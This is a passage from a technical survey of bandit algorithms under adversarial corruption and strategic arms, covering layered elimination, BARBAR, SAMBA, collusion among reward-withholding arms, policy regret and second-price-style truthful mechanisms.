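The attacker in Jun and colleagues' model sees which arm the learner has pulled, then alters that arm's reward. Only that alteration counts toward the total corruption. The adversary in Lykouris and colleagues' model sees the learner's probabilities and past choices, as well as every arm's current true reward, but it alters the rewards before the learner draws an arm. The corruption in each round is the largest alteration to any arm, including arms the learner doesn't pull.

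Whether the adversary acts before or after the learner draws an arm makes no difference against a deterministic algorithm such as UCB, because the adversary can predict the next pull, but it matters a great deal against a randomized one. Suppose a learner pulls an arm with probability 1% and, like EXP3, divides the reward it sees by 0.01. An adversary that acts before the draw and lowers the arm's reward by 1 lowers the learner's estimate by 100 with probability 1%, or by 1 on average. An adversary that waits until the learner has drawn the arm can lower the estimate by 100 with the same change to the reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) identifies this amplification as the main difficulty for such algorithms.

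EXP3 therefore already has a reasonable guarantee against an adversary that moves first, since measuring regret with true rewards instead of observed ones adds at most 2C to its usual bound. But it does not achieve logarithmic regret when C is small.

Randomizing isn't enough to make a learner robust. In *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2021), Xu, Kumar and Abernethy show that an attacker who never sees the learner's choices can cause linear regret in any algorithm that chooses arms using only their average rewards and pull counts, even when the total alteration grows more slowly than T. Such algorithms include Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, which both randomize. A robust algorithm also has to limit how long false data can influence it.

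### Layered elimination

If the learner knows C, the limit on the total alteration, it can run successive elimination and add C/n to the confidence width of an arm with n pulls. The alterations can't shift the arm's average by more than C/n, so the learner is unlikely to drop the best arm. But the added width makes it keep worse arms for longer, which increases regret even if nobody alters any rewards.

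Lykouris and colleagues solve both problems by running about log₂ T copies of successive elimination, which they call layers. Each layer keeps its own averages and its own list of surviving arms. In every round, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a layer at random, choosing layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Any leftover probability goes to layer 1.
2. In that layer, it pulls the surviving arm with the fewest pulls, and records the reward in that layer only.
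3. If one arm's average exceeds another's by more than the sum of their confidence widths, it drops the worse arm from this layer and from every faster layer.
4. If the layer it drew has no arms left, it pulls a survivor from the fastest layer that still has one.

Layer 1 runs about half the time and learns quickly, but an adversary can easily fool it. The slower layers receive less of the corruption because they run less often. If C is 100, layer 7 runs on average once in 128 rounds, so it receives less than 1 unit of corruption on average. With high probability it receives at most order log T, and the learner widens its confidence intervals slightly to allow for this. The adversary can't save its alterations for the rounds when layer 7 runs, because it moves before the layer is drawn.

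Layer 7 needs about log T / Δ_i² pulls of a bad arm i to drop it. It cycles through up to K arms and runs about once every C rounds, so this can take KC log T / Δ_i² rounds. In the meantime, an adversary may have tricked the faster layers into pulling arm i almost every time, at a loss of Δ_i per pull. The regret from arm i is then about KC log T / Δ_i. To hold with high probability, the full bound has another logarithm:

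O( Σ over worse arms of (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δ_i ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Without corruption, this is of order log² T, because each of the log T layers has to explore for itself.

Lykouris and colleagues also show that the term for arm i can use, instead of C, the larger of the total alteration to arm i's rewards and the total alteration to the best arm's rewards. Altering the rewards of any other arm therefore leaves the term for arm i unchanged.

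### Giving bad arms another chance

The weakness of this bound is that it multiplies C by the inverse gaps. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replace it with

O( KC + Σ over worse arms of (log T / Δ_i) · log((K/δ) log T) ).

With K = 2 arms, a gap of Δ = 0.2 and C = 100, the corruption term falls from KC/Δ = 1,000 to KC = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

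Their algorithm, BARBAR, never eliminates an arm. It divides the game into epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, it estimates each arm's gap using only the rewards from the previous epoch. During the epoch, it draws arms at random with probabilities proportional to 1/(estimated gap)², so an arm that looked bad still gets some pulls.

The random order protects rarely pulled arms, because the adversary doesn't know in advance when the learner will pull them and so can't concentrate its effort on those rounds. If it alters rewards by C_m in an epoch of N_m rounds, it shifts each arm's average by at most about 2C_m/N_m beyond ordinary noise. The damage then fades, since the learner discards old rewards and later epochs are longer.

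The constants in the proof are large. With two arms, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the first epoch lasts more than 21,000 rounds, during which BARBAR pulls both arms about equally often.

BARBAR's regret can actually grow by the factor K in the corruption term. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which one arm always gives reward 1 and the other K − 1 always give 0. The adversary makes the good arm give 0 for one whole epoch, using a total corruption of C. All the arms now look alike, so BARBAR pulls each of them about C times in the next epoch. This makes that epoch K times as long as it would otherwise be, and BARBAR loses about (K − 1)C in reward.

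But no algorithm can do better than order C, even if it knows C in advance. Gupta and colleagues prove this with one arm that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so the total corruption is C on average. Both arms then pay 1 half the time on average, whichever is the good one. As in the argument with two indistinguishable worlds, the learner's expected losses in the two cases sum to 2C, so it loses at least C in one of them.

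### Removing the extra factors

Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor K if the learner knew the smallest gap, the best mean or C, but left the general case open. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove the factor in the general case with an algorithm named BARBAT. It fixes the length of every epoch in advance, so the adversary can't lengthen one. Any pulls left over go to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. That arm may be bad, so BARBAT also uses stricter confidence levels as the epochs get longer.

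Follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms also remove the extra logarithm. In each round, they solve an optimization problem to find the probabilities that would have done best on past estimated rewards, with a penalty that keeps the probabilities spread out.

*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) avoids that computation by using an existing algorithm, SAMBA. SAMBA stores one probability per arm and no past rewards, so it uses an altered reward only once. After each pull, it shifts some probability between the arm with the highest probability and the other arms, in proportion to the reward and a step size α. When the best arm has at least half the probability, SAMBA recovers from an alteration of size c in about 4c/Δ rounds on average, where Δ is the smallest gap.

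The table gives the bounds, without constants and minor terms, for a learner that doesn't know C and an adversary that moves before the draw.

| Algorithm | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| Layered elimination | (KC + 1) · Σ log² T / Δ_i |
| BARBAR | KC + Σ log² T / Δ_i |
| BARBAT | C + Σ log² T / Δ_i |
| Follow-the-regularized-leader | C + Σ log T / Δ_i |
| SAMBA | C/Δ + K log T / Δ |

Liu and colleagues call SAMBA's bound asymptotically optimal, but they treat the gaps as constants. If the smallest gap, Δ, is 0.01, the corruption term is 100C. SAMBA also needs a step size α below Δ/(μ(1) − Δ), so the learner has to know something about Δ. Without corruption, the bound is K log T / (αΔ) plus a constant. Since α has to shrink with Δ, the logarithmic term grows like 1/Δ² when Δ is small.

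In simulations with nine arms and 100,000 rounds, a SAMBA run took about 2.3 seconds, compared with 1,733 seconds for an algorithm that solves an optimization problem each round. With ten arms and C = 3,000, SAMBA's average regret was 1,055, while the four other algorithms ranged from 3,323 to 6,285. The adversary in these tests followed a fixed schedule, altering consecutive rewards in the middle of the game, and one that adapted to SAMBA's probabilities could do more damage.

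### If the adversary sees the choice first

None of the bounds in the table apply to an adversary that sees which arm the learner pulls before altering the rewards. Suppose that one of K arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the adversary hides the good arm by changing its reward to 0. If the adversary has to move first, it uses one unit of its corruption budget C in every round and runs out after C rounds. If it sees the choice first, it uses a unit only when the learner pulls the good arm, so it can hide that arm for C pulls. A learner that tries all arms equally often wastes about (K − 1)C pulls on the other arms before the budget runs out. This is why the unavoidable loss is of order KC for this adversary and only of order C for one that has to move first.

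Wang and colleagues show that a learner who knows C can match this by using successive elimination with C/n added to the confidence widths, a method Lykouris and colleagues had proposed for this case. Their tighter analysis gives regret of order Σ log T / Δ_i + KC, where the original analysis had C/Δ_i for each worse arm instead of the KC term. The algorithm doesn't randomize, so the same bound holds even when the adversary sees its choices.

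Di and Gu obtain a similar result without assuming that the true rewards follow fixed distributions. In their setting, each arm is a vector with d entries, and its reward is a weighted sum of those entries. The adversary can choose new weights every round and alter the reward after seeing the learner's choice. With K arms and known C, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can avoid the dC term. Ordinary arms with nothing in common correspond to d = K, so the corruption term is again KC.

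If the learner doesn't know C, the regret guarantees are much weaker, unless it can verify some rewards independently. An algorithm whose regret is a power of log T without an attack can suffer linear regret when C is about that large. So no bound can be a power of log T plus a power of C, although BARBAR achieves a bound of this form against the adversary that moves first. By the same reasoning, an algorithm whose regret is of order √T without an attack can suffer linear regret when C is of order √T. Any bound of the form √T + C^β must then reach order T at C = √T, so β has to be at least 2.

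Wang and colleagues achieve this exponent with an algorithm whose regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. It runs successive elimination in phases that double in length, and guesses a value of C for each phase. The guess starts at no more than √T/K and eventually halves from one phase to the next. Once it falls below the true C, the learner may drop the best arm by mistake, but it still has enough protection to keep an arm that is nearly as good. The total loss from such mistakes is at most of order KC². With a million rounds and C = 1,000, KC² is larger than T, so the bound is useless. Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm with regret of order √(KC)·T^(2/3), whose bound is better once C exceeds about T^(4/9), or roughly 460 for a million rounds.

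The realistic adversary depends on where the rewards are altered. Jun and colleagues note that large recommendation systems often record the choice and the reward separately and join them later, so someone who tampers with the joined data sees both. A competitor who posts fake reviews in advance is closer to the adversary that moves first.

### A leader who exploits UCB's memory

An opponent can also mislead UCB without falsifying any reward, if the opponent's actions determine the rewards. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) studies a repeated game between a leader and a follower. In each round the leader picks a mixture of its actions, and the follower, who learns with UCB, picks one action and sees only its own reward. The leader first makes one target action very rewarding for the follower. It then switches to a mixture that serves its own interests, while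 the follower keeps choosing the target action because that action's past rewards were high.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The leader knows both players' payoffs and sees the follower's averages and pull counts. It must have one mixture that makes the target action the follower's best choice by a clear margin, and another that gives the leader more than V when the follower plays the target, even though some other action would be better for the follower. V is the most the leader could earn per round by committing to one mixture against a follower who knows the payoffs and responds optimally, breaking ties in the leader's favour.

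Suppose the preparation phase lasts τ rounds and the follower then stays locked in for L rounds. The leader earns more than VT in total if

L · (leader's payoff during lock-in − V) > τ · (V − leader's worst payoff during preparation).

This assumes that the leader returns to the optimal fixed mixture once the follower escapes. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most τ during the preparation. If τ is of order √(T ln T), so is this loss, and a lock-in lasting on the order of T rounds makes the deception profitable. But Kocabay and colleagues assume both lengths rather than deriving them from UCB's behaviour.

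The paper's simulation shows why the assumption about lock-in is demanding. In a game with two actions per player, the follower received 1 per round from the target during about 1,000 rounds of preparation, and 0.45 per round afterwards. The target's average reward fell slowly until it reached the other action's index, about 0.58, after some 3,500 rounds. This lock-in is roughly (1 − 0.58)/(0.58 − 0.45), or 3.2, times as long as the preparation, plus a little extra from the target's own bonus. A short preparation can therefore produce a lock-in of order T only if the other action's index is below, or barely above, the reward the follower gets while locked in.

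Over 200,000 rounds, the deceptive leader earned 150,188, compared with 95,009 for an honest leader who always played the optimal fixed mixture. Neither reached VT, which is about 181,818 because V is 10/11 for these payoffs. The honest leader fell short because its mixture left the follower indifferent between the two actions, and UCB doesn't break ties in the leader's favour. The deceptive leader earned only about 3,500 from the lock-in itself. Most of its advantage came later, when it had returned to the fixed mixture and the follower chose the target more often because of the target's inflated record.

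In randomly generated games with ten actions per player, deception reduced the leader's average earnings from 9,897 to 2,107. In the two-action game, a follower that discarded its old data after a sharp drop in rewards escaped the deception within three rounds, and the deceptive leader did slightly worse than the honest one. A follower using EXP3 escaped within about 14 rounds, but the deceptive leader still did much better than the honest one on average, though results varied widely between runs.

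## Arms that keep part of the reward and collude

A contractor who pockets part of each budget does best when its rivals also deliver little, because the client then has no better option and the contractor doesn't need to look better than it is. Braverman and colleagues study this problem in their withholding model, where the pulled arm passes part of its reward to the learner and keeps the rest. The arms know the learner's algorithm and can use this to choose how much to pass on.

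### Two arms that produce 1 and 0.8

Suppose arm 1 always produces 1 and arm 2 always produces 0.8. If they compete for pulls, arm 1 wins by passing on slightly more than 0.8 to the learner, which arm 2 can't match without a loss. If both pass on nothing and the learner pulls them equally often, each keeps everything it produces.

| Average per round | Arm 1 keeps | Arm 2 keeps | Learner receives |
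|---|---|---|---|
| The arms compete | about 0.2 | 0 | about 0.8 |
| The arms pay nothing and share the pulls | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Sharing the pulls reduces total output from 1 to 0.9, because half the pulls go to the worse arm. Both arms still gain a lot by leaving less reward for the learner.

As in a cartel, each arm has an incentive to cheat. If arm 2 gives the learner nothing regardless of what arm 1 does, arm 1 can give 0.01 per round, win nearly all the pulls and keep 0.99 each time. The agreement holds only if the other arm notices the cheating and can make it unprofitable.

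### When arms see each other's payments

Under explicit observation, each arm can easily notice when the other breaks the collusion. Each arm passes on nothing until the other passes on something, then passes on its entire reward in every later round.

The learner's own algorithm then makes cheating unprofitable. Braverman and colleagues assume that the algorithm has low regret against any sequence of offers, including offers that react to the learner's past choices. An arm's offer is the reward it would pass on if the learner pulled it in that round. Low regret means that, with high probability, the learner receives at most δ less than the best single arm offered over the game, where δ grows more slowly than T. Versions of EXP3 have this guarantee, but UCB doesn't, so the theorems below do not cover UCB.

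The proof is simplest when both arms always produce 1. Suppose arm 1 breaks the agreement in round t by paying x. Arm 2 then offers 1 in each of the remaining T − t rounds. Let n be the number of times the learner pulls arm 1 in those rounds, and P the total that arm 1 pays in them. The learner receives x from round t, P from arm 1 afterwards and T − t − n from arm 2. Since arm 2 offered T − t in all, the regret guarantee requires

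(T − t) − (x + P + T − t − n) ≤ δ, which simplifies to n − P ≤ δ + x.

The left side, n − P, is what arm 1 keeps after round t. In round t it keeps 1 − x, so from round t onwards it keeps at most δ + 1. It would have kept at least 0 by sticking to the agreement, so it gains at most δ + 1 by cheating, which is negligible compared with T in a long game. The strategies therefore form an approximate equilibrium in which the learner earns nothing.

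When the arms have unequal rewards, they can sustain collusion only if they can control how the learner divides its pulls. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0.8. If arm 1 stops colluding, arm 2 can punish it by passing on at most 0.8 per pull, so arm 1 can still keep about 0.2 per round. Arm 1 therefore has no reason to stop colluding if it already gets at least a fifth of the pulls. But when both arms pass on nothing, the learner has no regret however it divides its pulls. If it happened to pull only arm 2, arm 1 would start passing on some of its reward.

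### When arms see only who was pulled

Under tacit observation the arms also face a second problem. They can't see each other's payments, and an uneven division of pulls doesn't prove that anyone has cheated. Braverman and colleagues solve both problems with small payments. With two arms, the strategy works as follows:

1. Before each round, arm i works out p_i, the probability that the learner will pull it. It knows the algorithm, and it can infer the other arm's past payments because both arms follow the same formula.
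2. It offers θ(1 − p_i), where θ is about √(δ/T). An arm that the learner is neglecting therefore offers nearly θ, while one that the learner is almost sure to pull offers nearly nothing.
3. If the learner has pulled it fewer than t/2 − B times by some round t, the arm offers its full reward from then on. The tolerance B is of order √(Tδ).

These payments make it costly for the learner to favour one arm. In each round, it expects to receive

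θ·[p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] = 2θ·p_1·p_2,

which is at most θ/2. Suppose that over the first t rounds, the probabilities of pulling arm 2 add up to t/2 − S. Arm 2 then offered θ(t/2 + S) in total, while the learner received at most θt/2 on average. Its regret against arm 2 is therefore at least θS. This can't exceed δ, so S is at most δ/θ, or about √(Tδ).

The limit applies at every round t because the arms could stop passing on reward after t. That would freeze the regret at its current level, so a learner with a guarantee for the whole game must already meet that guarantee at t. Randomness in the learner's draws adds a smaller deviation, of order √(T log T). If both arms follow the formula, the learner therefore keeps their shares nearly equal, and a shortfall of more than B is strong evidence of cheating.

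Suppose arm 1 secretly passes on more reward than the formula prescribes. Until arm 2's shortfall reaches B, arm 1 receives at most B more than half of the pulls. After that, arm 2 offers 0.8 in every round, and the same accounting as before shows that arm 1 can keep only about 0.2 per round. Receiving half of the pulls was worth 0.5 per round to it, so its total gain from cheating is at most of order √(Tδ). Passing on less than the formula prescribes would save it at most θT, which is of the same order.

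The learner's total revenue is O(√(Tδ)). If δ is about √(T ln T), this grows roughly like T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, θ is about 0.06 and the learner earns at most about 30,000 if the arms follow the formula, compared with 800,000 if they compete. A better regret guarantee hurts the learner, because a smaller δ lets the arms control its choices with smaller payments.

Under the formula, an arm may have to hand over reward in a round when it produced none. Under a rule that forbids debt, the arm could instead hand over a suitable fraction of each reward, which gives the same average amount.

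### More than two arms

With K arms, each arm aims for 1/K of the pulls, and the learner's revenue is O(√(KTδ)). This version requires that

μ(1) − μ(2) ≤ μ(1)/K.

The right side is what the best arm earns per round from an equal share of the pulls. The left side is what it could keep by competing openly, since it would only have to outbid the second-best arm. No other arm can profit by competing, so the condition involves only the best arm's incentive to leave the collusion.

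Two arms that produce 1 and 0.8 meet the condition because the difference, 0.2, is less than 0.5. If the second arm produces only 0.3, the condition fails, since the better arm can keep 0.7 by competing, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by colluding. With ten arms, if the best produces 1, the second-best must produce at least 0.9. An equal-shares cartel is therefore harder to sustain as the number of arms grows, unless the top two are very similar.

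### Arms that talk to each other

Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2024) show in *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* that arms can collude even if a platform tries to prevent it by hiding which arms it pulls, as long as the arms can send each other messages.

In this model, the arms form a network in which each can talk only to its neighbours. To use the payment formula, an arm must know how likely the learner is to pull it. For many algorithms, that probability depends on one number for the arm and the average of that number across all arms. In EXP3, the number is an exponential function of the arm's estimated total payments.

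The arms estimate the average by gossip. Before each bandit round, every arm repeatedly replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. The weights are symmetric and sum to 1 for each arm, so the overall average stays the same while the estimates move closer together. Each exchange multiplies their distance from the true average by at most λ, a number below 1 that depends on the network. If λ is 0.8, fifty exchanges shrink the error at least about 70,000-fold. However, the estimates can start far apart with EXP3 because its numbers are exponentials.

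Each arm then offers θ(1 − p̂), where p̂ is its estimated probability, and tracks only its own pull count. If that count falls too far below an equal share of the pulls, the arm passes on its full reward. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that the revenue bound is again O(√(KTδ)), under the same condition on the two best arms.

An arm can now lie to its neighbours as well as to the learner. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that this gains it little, because either the lie leaves the pull counts roughly unchanged, or another arm notices that its own share has dropped and starts to compete. They only sketch the proof. Criteo's *Research Card*, a summary from the advertising company where two of them work, concludes that withholding information from individual arms does not by itself prevent a bad equilibrium.

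The researchers tested the strategy on a version of EXP3 with ten arms and 500,000 rounds. Three arms had means of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and the other seven had means of 0.4. Each pair of arms was linked with probability 0.6, and the arms exchanged estimates fifty times per round. The learner pulled all ten about equally often and earned 105,169 in total. It would have earned 425,000 if it had received the second-best mean, 0.85, in every round.

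The experiment confirms that the payments even out the pulls, but it doesn't test the punishment. The strategy sets B to 7√(KTδ), which is about 825,000 here, while an equal share of the pulls is only 50,000, so no arm's count could fall far enough to trigger full payment. The arm with mean 0.9 kept about 0.69 per pull on a tenth of the pulls. If it had always paid 0.5, it would have outbid every other arm, since θ was about 0.24, and should have kept 0.4 per pull on most of the pulls. A much smaller B might deter this, because the shortfall allowed in the regret argument is only about √(Tδ/K), or 12,000, before accounting for chance.

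### Why ordinary regret misses the loss

In all these equilibria the learner has low regret, even though it loses almost everything it could have earned from competing arms. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, attribute this kind of failure to the benchmark. Ordinary regret compares the learner's reward with what it would have received from another arm, given the offers the arms made in response to its actual pulls. It therefore leaves out how those offers would have changed if the learner had pulled the other arm throughout.

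Their alternative, policy regret, lets the arms react to the alternative choices too. If f_t(i_1, …, i_t) is the payment in round t after the pulls i_1 to i_t, policy regret is

max over arms i of Σ f_t(i, …, i) − E[ Σ f_t(i_1, …, i_t) ],

where both sums run over all rounds. The two measures agree if the offers don't depend on earlier pulls.

One of their examples resembles the later collusion strategy. An adversary copies EXP3's calculations and sets each arm's loss to p, EXP3's current probability of pulling that arm. This drives EXP3 towards pulling all arms equally often, and its total loss grows in proportion to T. The total loss from pulling any single arm throughout would have grown more slowly. A loss of p corresponds to a payment of 1 − p, which is the colluding arms' formula with θ = 1.

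No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary that reacts to the learner's choices. Suppose the learner pulls a certain arm first with probability p. If the learner starts with that arm, the adversary sets every arm's reward to 0 for the rest of the game. If the learner starts with any other arm, the adversary sets them all to 1. Over T rounds, the learner loses about pT on average compared with starting on a different arm. Its ordinary regret is zero because all arms offer the same reward within each round.

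If the adversary remembers only the last m pulls, the learner can achieve sublinear policy regret by staying with each chosen arm for a block of τ rounds and treating the block's average payment as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of a block can reflect choices from earlier blocks. With a suitable τ, the policy regret is of order T^(2/3) when m and the number of arms are constant. This guarantee doesn't cover the colluding arms, because they remember a breach for the rest of the game.

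Policy regret does not always reveal collusion either. Under explicit observation, each arm keeps its full reward until one of them passes some on, whichever arms the learner pulls. Always pulling arm 1 would also have earned the learner nothing, so the learner's policy regret is zero.

Suppose two tacitly colluding arms both pass on their full rewards once either has fallen too far behind. A learner that pulled only arm 1 would trigger this after about 2B rounds, then collect arm 1's full reward until the end. Compared with that learner, a low-regret learner has linear policy regret. But a learner that announced this plan in advance would collect nothing, because arm 1 could keep its whole reward and still be pulled. Policy regret misses this because it holds the arms' strategies fixed, whereas real arms would choose new strategies for a new algorithm.

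Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that lowering one kind of regret can raise the other. For example, suppose the opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates at first and then copies the learner's previous move. The learner earns 0.6 per round if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 if only the learner defects and 0 if only the opponent does. Defecting always earns more against the opponent's current move, so low ordinary regret requires defecting almost every round, which earns about 0.2 per round. Steady cooperation would earn 0.6 per round, but its ordinary regret is 0.4 per round.

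The same paper proves that this conflict disappears in two-player games if both players use stable low-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few observations has little total effect on its choices over the game. EXP3 is stable, but a colluding arm is not, because one payment by a rival can change its behaviour for the rest of the game. The theorem therefore does not cover arms that punish.

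### The same algorithm can have good equilibria

Braverman and colleagues prove that every algorithm with low regret against adversarial offers has a bad approximate equilibrium. They do not prove that every equilibrium is bad, and in the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, open competition is also an approximate equilibrium.

Suppose arm 2 always offers 0.8 and arm 1 always offers 0.8 + ε, with ε = √(δ/T). Arm 2 can't profit by more than δ, since it would have to offer more than it produces to match arm 1. When arm 2 always offers 0.8, arm 1 can keep at most 0.2T + δ. If arm 1 always offers 0.8 + ε, it receives all but about δ/ε = √(Tδ) of the pulls and keeps 0.2 − ε on each, so it too could gain at most order √(Tδ) by deviating. Every offer is at least 0.8, so the learner earns at least 0.8T. The same learner with the same arms may thus earn the full second-best mean or almost nothing, depending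 on how the arms play.

Both arms prefer the collusive equilibrium, which is one reason to expect it among a few firms that deal with each other for a long time. To reach it, they must agree on θ and B and be able to predict the learner's choices, and the theorem does not show how they would agree. The equilibrium is also only approximate. Over a million rounds, √(Tδ) is about 61,000, while arm 1 earns roughly 500,000 from its share of the cartel. Even ignoring constants, the theorem does not rule out arm 1 raising its income by a tenth by cheating.

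Later work has not settled which equilibrium arms would reach under an ordinary low-regret algorithm. In their paper on debt-free reporting, Ben Yahmed and colleagues read the result as a warning against any algorithm that ignores incentives, but the theorem does not cover algorithms such as UCB. They also leave open whether suitable payments could make UCB work with arms that withhold reward. Esmaeili and colleagues rule out low-revenue equilibria for UCB and ε-greedy, but in a different model, where arms cannot see which arm the learner pulls and enough of them can reach the top level of performance.

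Braverman and colleagues instead change the learner's algorithm, using a mechanism that borrows from second-price auctions. The learner then earns at least the second-highest mean reward per round, minus a vanishing loss. This holds in every approximate equilibrium where no arm can gain more than a vanishing share of T by deviating.

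## Mechanisms that make honest payment an arm's best strategy

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders' own bids determine whether they win but not what they pay, so they can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. Braverman and colleagues adapt this idea to arms that withhold part of their rewards. The learner asks each arm once how much it can produce, then gives nearly all the pulls to the best arm at a price set by the second-best.

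A plain auction isn't enough, because arms report by paying the learner. An arm that expects to lose would rather pay nothing, which would make the winner's price zero. The learner therefore has to make it worthwhile for every arm, including the losers, to pay its true mean in the opening round.

### The mechanism step by step

Assume for now that each arm knows its own mean and can hand over more than it produced in a given round. Let u = 1 − ln μ_min, where μ_min is the smallest nonzero mean. The learner needs to know μ_min or a lower bound on it. It announces the following rules:

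1. It pulls every arm once. The amount w_i that arm i hands over is its report.
2. It tells the arm with the highest report what the second-highest report, w′, was, and pulls this arm for the next R = T − (u + 2)K − 1 rounds. The arm must hand over exactly w′ each time. If it ever fails to, the learner stops pulling it. If it never fails, it gets one more pull and may keep the whole reward.
3. It pulls every other arm once more and lets it keep the reward.
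4. It gives each arm u + ln w_i bonus pulls, if that number is positive, and again lets it keep the rewards. A fractional part becomes the probability of one further pull.

We can find the arms' best strategy by working backwards. Payments in steps 3 and 4 don't affect anything later, so an arm keeps all of its rewards in those steps. In step 2, each payment of w′ buys the next pull, which is worth the arm's mean μ on average. An arm whose mean is at least w′ therefore pays throughout the step, while an arm with a lower mean stops at once and keeps the one reward it has received.

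Leaving aside any profit from step 2's payments, an arm with mean μ that reports w expects to keep

(μ − w) + μ(u + ln w) + μ.

The first term comes from the opening pull, the second from the bonus pulls, and the third from the single free pull that every arm gets. The derivative with respect to w is −1 + μ/w, which is positive when w is below μ and negative when w is above it, so the total peaks at w = μ. An arm that raises its report by a cent loses a cent immediately and gains μ/w cents in bonus pulls, so the increase is profitable only while w is below μ.

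The bonus consists of pulls, which are worth more to a better arm, so better arms choose higher reports. If the bonus were cash and depended only on the report, every arm would choose the same report, whatever its mean. In *Learning Algorithms in Strategic Environments*, a thesis that includes a later version of this work, Schneider (2018) traces the bonus to the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of rewarding forecasters so that they state their true beliefs.

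The constant u stops arms from reporting zero. An arm that reports zero gets no bonus pulls and keeps 2μ in total. An honest arm keeps μ(1 + u + ln μ), which is at least 2μ because u + ln μ is at least 1.

The chance of winning step 2 doesn't change this, because the price w′ comes from the other arms' reports and an honest report wins whenever the arm's mean is above that price. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy.

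### Three arms and 10,000 rounds

Suppose the arms have means of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and T = 10,000. Then u is about 2.2, and step 2 lasts 9,986 rounds.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pulls at the price of 0.6 | 9,986 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected bonus pulls | 1.98 | 1.69 | 1 |
| Expected amount kept | 1,999.6 | 1.62 | 0.6 |
| Amount handed over | 5,992.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

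The learner receives about 5,993, compared with a benchmark of μ(2)T = 6,000. The shortfall is at most (u + 2)K + 1 rounds of payment at the second-best mean, a number that doesn't depend on T. Braverman and colleagues state the guarantee as μ(2)T − o(T), which also allows K and u to grow slowly with T.

However, the arms lose very little by lying. If arm 2 reports 0.4, it expects to keep 1.57 instead of 1.62, while arm 1's price falls to 0.4 and the learner loses nearly 2,000. If arm 2 reports 0.9, it wins, refuses to pay arm 1's 0.8, and keeps 1.56, and the learner collects almost nothing. A strategy can be dominant by a margin of only 0.05, which a careless or spiteful arm might ignore.

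### Raising the cost of a lie

Schneider shows how this can fail when two arms have equal means and both report honestly. The price then equals the winner's mean, and the winner refuses to pay. It loses only its free pull, worth at most 1, so these strategies form an approximate equilibrium in which the learner earns almost nothing.

The remedy is to do everything in blocks of B pulls. The opening report becomes an average over B pulls, the free pull becomes B free pulls, and the learner multiplies the bonus pulls by B as well. The winner's average payment may also fall short of w′ by a small buffer, which lets the mechanism handle honest arms whose payments vary by chance. If ε is the most that any arm could gain by deviating, the learner sets

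B = 2·ε^(1/4)·T^(3/4) / μ_min.

A winning arm that refuses to pay loses free pulls worth more than ε. Braverman and colleagues state in the 2019 version of their paper that the learner then earns μ(2)T − o(T) in every ε-approximate equilibrium where ε grows more slowly than T.

This guarantee requires an extremely long game. Even with the three arms above and ε = 1, the opening, free and bonus pulls fit only if T exceeds about 240 million. The learner must also choose ε in advance, although ε depends on how carefully the arms pursue their own interest.

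### Why the learner can't be promised more than μ(2)

In the example, arm 1 keeps 0.2 of the 0.8 it produces per round. A learner that knew arm 1's mean could demand 0.79 per round, and the arm would have to accept or earn nothing. Without knowing the mean, the learner has to rely on the arm's report, and Braverman and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee the learner any fixed fraction of the difference between μ(1) and μ(2).

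Suppose a mechanism guaranteed half of the difference. Consider four worlds in which the second-best mean is 0.5 and the best arm's mean is 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 or 1. In world i, let b_i be the best arm's mean, x_i the share of rounds in which the learner pulls that arm, and p_i the arm's average payment per round, taken over all rounds. The arm keeps b_i·x_i − p_i per round.

The best arm in world 2 can imitate the best arm in world 1. It would then get the same pulls and make the same payments, but produce 0.125 more on each pull. For honesty to be its best strategy, it must keep at least as much when honest, so it keeps at least 0.125·x_1. By the same argument, the best arm in world 3 keeps at least 0.125·(x_1 + x_2), and the best arm in world 4 keeps at least 0.125·(x_1 + x_2 + x_3).

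The learner receives whatever the best arm produces and doesn't keep, plus at most 0.5 in each round when it pulls another arm. For this to reach the promised 0.5 + (b_i − 0.5)/2, the shares must satisfy

x_i ≥ 1/2 + (x_1 + … + x_(i−1)) / i.

This gives x_1 ≥ 0.5, x_2 ≥ 0.75, x_3 ≥ 0.92 and x_4 ≥ 1.04. The last is impossible because the learner can't pull an arm in more than 100% of the rounds.

For a general fraction α, the same calculation gives x_i ≥ α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i). This sum grows without limit, so enough worlds always produce a contradiction. For α = 0.1, the contradiction requires more than 12,000 worlds, with means that differ by tiny amounts. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for all possible means, but it does not rule out that a learner with good prior information could earn more than μ(2) on the means it expects.

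### Arms that have to learn their own means

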